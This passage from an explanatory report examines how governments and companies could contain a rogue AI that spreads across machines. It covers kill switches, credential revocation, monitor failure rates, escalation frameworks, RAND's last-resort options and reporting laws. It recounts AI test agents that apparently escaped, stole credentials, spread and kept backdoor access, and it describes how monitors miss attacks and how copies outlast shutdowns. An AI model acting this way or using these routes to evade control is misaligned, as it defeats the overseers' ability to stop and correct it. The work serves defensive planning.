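| Days waited | Copies | Miss rate stays at 1% | Miss rate halves every three days | Miss rate falls to a third every three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
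| 3 | 10 | 14.6 | 9.9 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 20 | 23.2 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 40 | 38.1 | 9.9 | 6.5 |

Waiting reduces the harm from missed copies only if the miss rate falls faster than the number of copies grows. Defenders also have to count the harm the AI does while they wait. If that harm is 1 every three days, the totals in the last column become 9.9, 9.3, 9.2 and 9.5, so the best time to act is after about six days. Defenders in a real search wouldn't know these rates precisely, but they could track whether they are finding copies faster than new ones appear, and act immediately if they are falling behind.

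Waiting is also better when defenders are unsure whom they are fighting. In 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks while preparing for possible military action in Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators first blamed Iraq. Baliga and colleagues recount that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it learned that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

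## What can responders do without a complete map?

Responders who find an intruder in a network have to choose between acting and watching. Cutting off the intruder limits the damage but shows it what the responders have found. Watching longer can reveal more of the footprint but gives the intruder time to spread.

Guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, leaves responders to decide when to act. According to its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), some attackers monitor how defenders respond and change their methods to escape. CISA therefore advises federal agencies to learn as much as they can before acting, to avoid "tipping off" the attacker, while considering the risk of leaving the attacker in place. Before removing an attacker, an agency should also account for every route the attacker could use to return. An agency may be able to do this on its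 own network, but a rogue AI could also be running on machines that belong to strangers.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), newer guidance from the US standards agency NIST, gives more attention to speed. Responders sometimes move an attacker into a sandbox to study it, but NIST cautions that this delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or reach other systems. It suggests letting security software contain some attacks automatically, for example by moving an infected computer to an isolated network. It also suggests authorising internet and cloud companies in advance to act on an organisation's behalf.

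### When the attacker works at machine speed

Watching a human intruder for a day may do little harm, but at the speed of Palisade's copying experiment, a single chain of AI copies would reach more than two dozen further machines in that time. The July agents were quick too. By OpenAI's timeline, they posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board, where any other agent could use them, 26 minutes after first extracting them. About four hours after running their first command on a Hugging Face server, they had a key to the company's private network. A team that reviewed the evidence each morning could have missed both steps.

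An attacker's speed also makes a partial response riskier, since the surviving copies could adapt within minutes. But a fast attacker leaves more evidence per hour. Hugging Face's reconstruction shows about 320 actions an hour on July 11, so investigators could have learned a lot by watching even briefly.

The best compromise is probably to isolate individual machines automatically, since that is easy to reverse, and to prepare the larger steps so that they all happen at once. Responders should also save a machine's memory and disk before wiping it, as CISA recommends. If the machine hosted a rogue AI, these could contain the AI's weights, its notes and the addresses of other hosts.

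### Measures that need little or no map

Some measures protect people even if nobody knows where the AI is. The table starts with the one that requires the least knowledge of the AI.

| Measure | What responders have to know | What it stops | What it misses | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running essential services by hand | Their own equipment | Some of the harm from an attack | The AI itself | Yes, once the computers are safe |
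| Isolating critical systems | Their own network connections | New attacks from outside | An intruder already inside | Yes, but service suffers meanwhile |
| Revoking credentials | Which accounts and keys exist | Logins with stolen passwords and keys | Other ways in | They issue new ones, which can take days |
| Stopping a model family at its developer | Which model is involved | Every agent that needs the developer's servers | Stolen weights and open models | Yes, if the developer keeps the weights |
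| Limiting access to large clusters | Where the clusters are and who runs them | Growth of large models | Small models and hijacked machines | Yes, though customers lose time |

Manual operation works only if someone has prepared for it. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Operators restored power within hours by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand, but the control centres took months to recover fully. A company that has removed its manual switches, or no longer employs anyone who can use them, could not do this. Preparing also makes it easier to refuse the demands of anyone who threatens the grid, because an attack would do less damage.

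Isolating a system can cause serious disruption when nobody knows how far an intruder has got. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline found ransomware on its business network and shut down its fuel pipeline in case the attackers could reach the controls. The pipeline was shut for five days, and filling stations across the south-eastern United States ran out of fuel. A company that had already separated its controls from its office network could have kept pumping with more confidence.

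On July 20, OpenAI isolated the research environment where the tests ran by blocking all outgoing network access, without first finding every compromised agent. It also required every job there to run in a stronger sandbox and began rebuilding the compromised cluster from scratch. Rebuilding removes hidden programs without anyone having to find them, but it can't remove programs on other companies' machines.

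Revoking credentials worked well for Hugging Face, which locked the agents out a week before it knew whose they were. But if an intruder has stolen the key that a server uses to sign its access passes, defenders have to replace that key before they cancel the passes. Otherwise the intruder can make new passes as fast as defenders cancel them. The agents that took over OpenAI's package server on July 19 could do this, and OpenAI notes that they didn't need to leave a program running there because they could let themselves back in at any time. Waiting for stolen credentials to expire is also unsafe, since agents had obtained passes earlier in July that were valid for a year.

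Having the developer switch off a model is unusually effective against agents that have no weights of their own. It disables even harnesses that nobody has found, in any country. The developer still has to find all its own copies, which took OpenAI until July 29. It can't switch off weights that have already been stolen, and nobody can recall an open model such as Qwen. Switching off a popular commercial model would also cut off its paying customers, possibly including the investigators. Hugging Face avoided that risk by running an open model on its own hardware.

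If the rogue AI is a large model, cloud companies could freeze new rentals of, say, eight or more GPUs. This would stop it from renting more servers even if nobody had identified its accounts, but copies already running would continue. To stop those, the companies would have to cut off every customer they couldn't verify. A customer's training job could usually resume from its last saved checkpoint, but a hospital's diagnostic service would be unavailable during the cutoff. Gruetzemacher writes that such measures work only if the AI depends on computers that the authorities can control, and a capable AI may have moved to consumer devices.

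### The emergency stops companies have built

By late 2026 several companies had ways to stop their agents quickly. OpenAI uses AI to monitor its models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, so a pause could come about an hour after the finding. OpenAI is also working on ways to stop tests automatically when nobody answers an alert and to halt every job of a given type across the company.

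The most useful part of the rule is that staff need a reason to let the activity continue. After the port sweep on June 27, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Under the new rule they should have paused it, because the alarm was real. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is easier to design a monitor that catches an attack after studying that attack.

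In Anthropic's published tests, its monitor missed more than half of the simulated attacks on average. Axios reports that Anthropic ran ten trials with 40 attacks for its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks in every trial and 20 in none. It must have caught each of the other 12 in one to nine trials, so it caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks in an average trial. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed.

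MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that stops an agent by blocking the credentials it needs. According to Axios, an operator can use it on a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft says it works even if the agent tries to evade it. Blocking credentials is a sensible way to protect the systems that accept them, but an agent with its own weights could keep running and attack something else.

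OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor a model only where they run it, so none of these products would let them monitor a copy on someone else's server. The stops are most valuable before weights escape, or when an outside agent still has to send its requests to the developer.

### Automatic stops and deliberate escalation

Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to accidents and to an AI that is working against its controllers. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow, the framework relies on circuit breakers. These stop a system automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. Against an adversary, officials would escalate deliberately:

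- Class 0 covers extra monitoring and isolating particular systems, up to a single data centre.
- Class 1 covers shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and disabling robots.
- Class 2 covers shutting down power and industrial production across a wide area, which could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

The distinction is harder to apply at the start of an incident, when responders may not know which kind they face. In July Hugging Face saw a determined attacker, while OpenAI's staff had earlier seen a test behaving oddly, though both were looking at the same kind of agents. Automatically stopping a small part of a system makes sense in either case.

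False alarms are the reason not to automate the largest shutdowns. Suppose a circuit breaker checks for trouble every minute and is wrong once in a million checks. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999999⁵²⁵⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 41%.

A company could tolerate that for one group of servers, but a country could not for its electricity supply. Gruetzemacher would likewise, with rare exceptions, keep Class 2 for cases with very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

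Deciding when to turn everything back on may be harder. Gruetzemacher argues that containment has to last until defenders have removed the threat, because otherwise the AI can start again from where it was. Defenders can't prove they have found every copy, so applying this rule strictly would keep the measures in place forever. Gruetzemacher recognises that disconnecting systems indefinitely, or replacing the computers and network equipment, would be the surest solution, but doubts anyone would choose it unless the damage was close to existential. A more practical suggestion in the framework is to restart computers in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. Defenders could then reconnect them in stages and stop if the AI reappeared.

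In a scenario exercise in Washington, according to one participant, the AI went rogue so openly that the players agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few other computers. The players had also switched off the other AIs that might have helped them against it, and they judged that they had lost. A game's outcome depends on what its players assume an AI can do, so this isn't evidence about a real shutdown, but it shows how a slow and apparently total response could miss a few copies.

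A long shutdown would be less dangerous if people had prepared for it. Gruetzemacher recommends investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power so that leaders would be willing to order one. This is good advice, and most of these preparations would also help in a storm or a war. Gruetzemacher also suggests that visible preparations could deter an AI from trying to take control. That is less certain, because an AI with few copies might attack sooner if the threat of a shutdown became more credible.

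### RAND's options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options for stopping a rogue AI worldwide if local measures failed. The United States might be able to carry out each one alone and quickly, but the paper finds serious problems with all three. It considers only an AI that threatens the survival of the government or of humanity. It does not assess local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so its findings do not apply to them.

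The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse of up to 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long and possibly destroy the electronics attached to it. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a field of at least three-quarters of that strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering even a tenth of it would take

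15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Buildings would weaken the pulse. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the field to about a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection. Long power lines pick up much more energy than short wires, so the attack could ruin the electricity grid while many of the AI's chips survived. Both the AI and the people trying to stop it would then lose their power supply. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, and notes that cutting power to the targets would usually be better if defenders know where they are.

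Shutting down the internet would aim to stop an AI from spreading and to prevent its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers several ways to do it:

| What the government would shut down | Why it might work | Why Vermeer doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between the largest networks | Most of the internet would become unreachable | Most of the companies that run these networks are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes |
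| The root servers of the domain-name system | Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are American | Saved copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI can use numerical addresses instead |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key cables could disrupt most traffic | There are more than 1,000 exchanges, plus private cables and satellites |

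Even a successful internet shutdown would leave every copy where it was, and a copy with its own weights could keep working on a single machine throughout. Defenders would have to organise the clean-up without the internet, and banks, emergency services and power companies would lose it too.

The last option is to use specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find copies and delete them. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative. A hunter that was safe to release might be too restricted to defeat the rogue AI, and a less restricted one might escape control. A hunter would have one advantage, because defenders could give it whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power.

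A much simpler precedent, the Welchia worm, went badly. Released in August 2003, it broke into Windows computers, removed another worm called Blaster and installed the missing security update, but it created so much traffic that it disrupted the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. A modern hunter also couldn't reach weights on a disconnected disk. Gruetzemacher would use these tools to clean up after containment rather than to achieve it.

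Vermeer concludes that governments should plan with partners before a crisis and put most of their effort into prevention. Vermeer's assessment rests on published research and reasoning, not tests, and nobody could safely test a worldwide internet shutdown. Gruetzemacher, who reaches similar conclusions, reviewed the paper for RAND, so the two works are not fully independent.

### Who has to report, and who can order a shutdown

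In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and that developers practise their escalation plans. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

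Two months later California passed SB 53, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The European Union's AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports.

| Rule | What a developer has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
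| SB 53 | Loss of control, or theft of weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
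| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and urgent warnings go to an authority that can act on them, such as the police. EU reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting.

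The July attack injured nobody, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the agents' behaviour met the law's test for deception. This is a strange gap in a law meant to give early warning, because the next escape might do much more harm. The law's duties also fall on developers, so it would not require a hosting company to report a copy of a small open model that it found spreading through its servers. Each deadline starts only when a company knows about the incident, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to find out.

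NIST advises companies to decide in advance which staff may disconnect or shut down equipment. No US federal agency appears to have a general power to order an AI model switched off, and SB 53 doesn't give California one. The president can close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, and the energy secretary can issue emergency orders to protect the grid once the president has declared a grid emergency. Congress didn't write either power with a rogue AI in mind, and lawyers would probably dispute their scope.

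Getting permission from an American court is a better-tested option. In April 2021, a court allowed the FBI to delete malicious programs from hundreds of hacked email servers in the United States without asking the owners first. The FBI had to know which servers to clean, so responders need at least a partial map to use this option.

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, though that would not remove a stolen copy. China's cybersecurity law lets the central government restrict communications in a region during a major security incident. Neither power lets a government switch off a server in another country. A call to the hosting company may work sooner than a formal request, because hosting contracts usually allow a company to suspend a customer whose server is attacking others.
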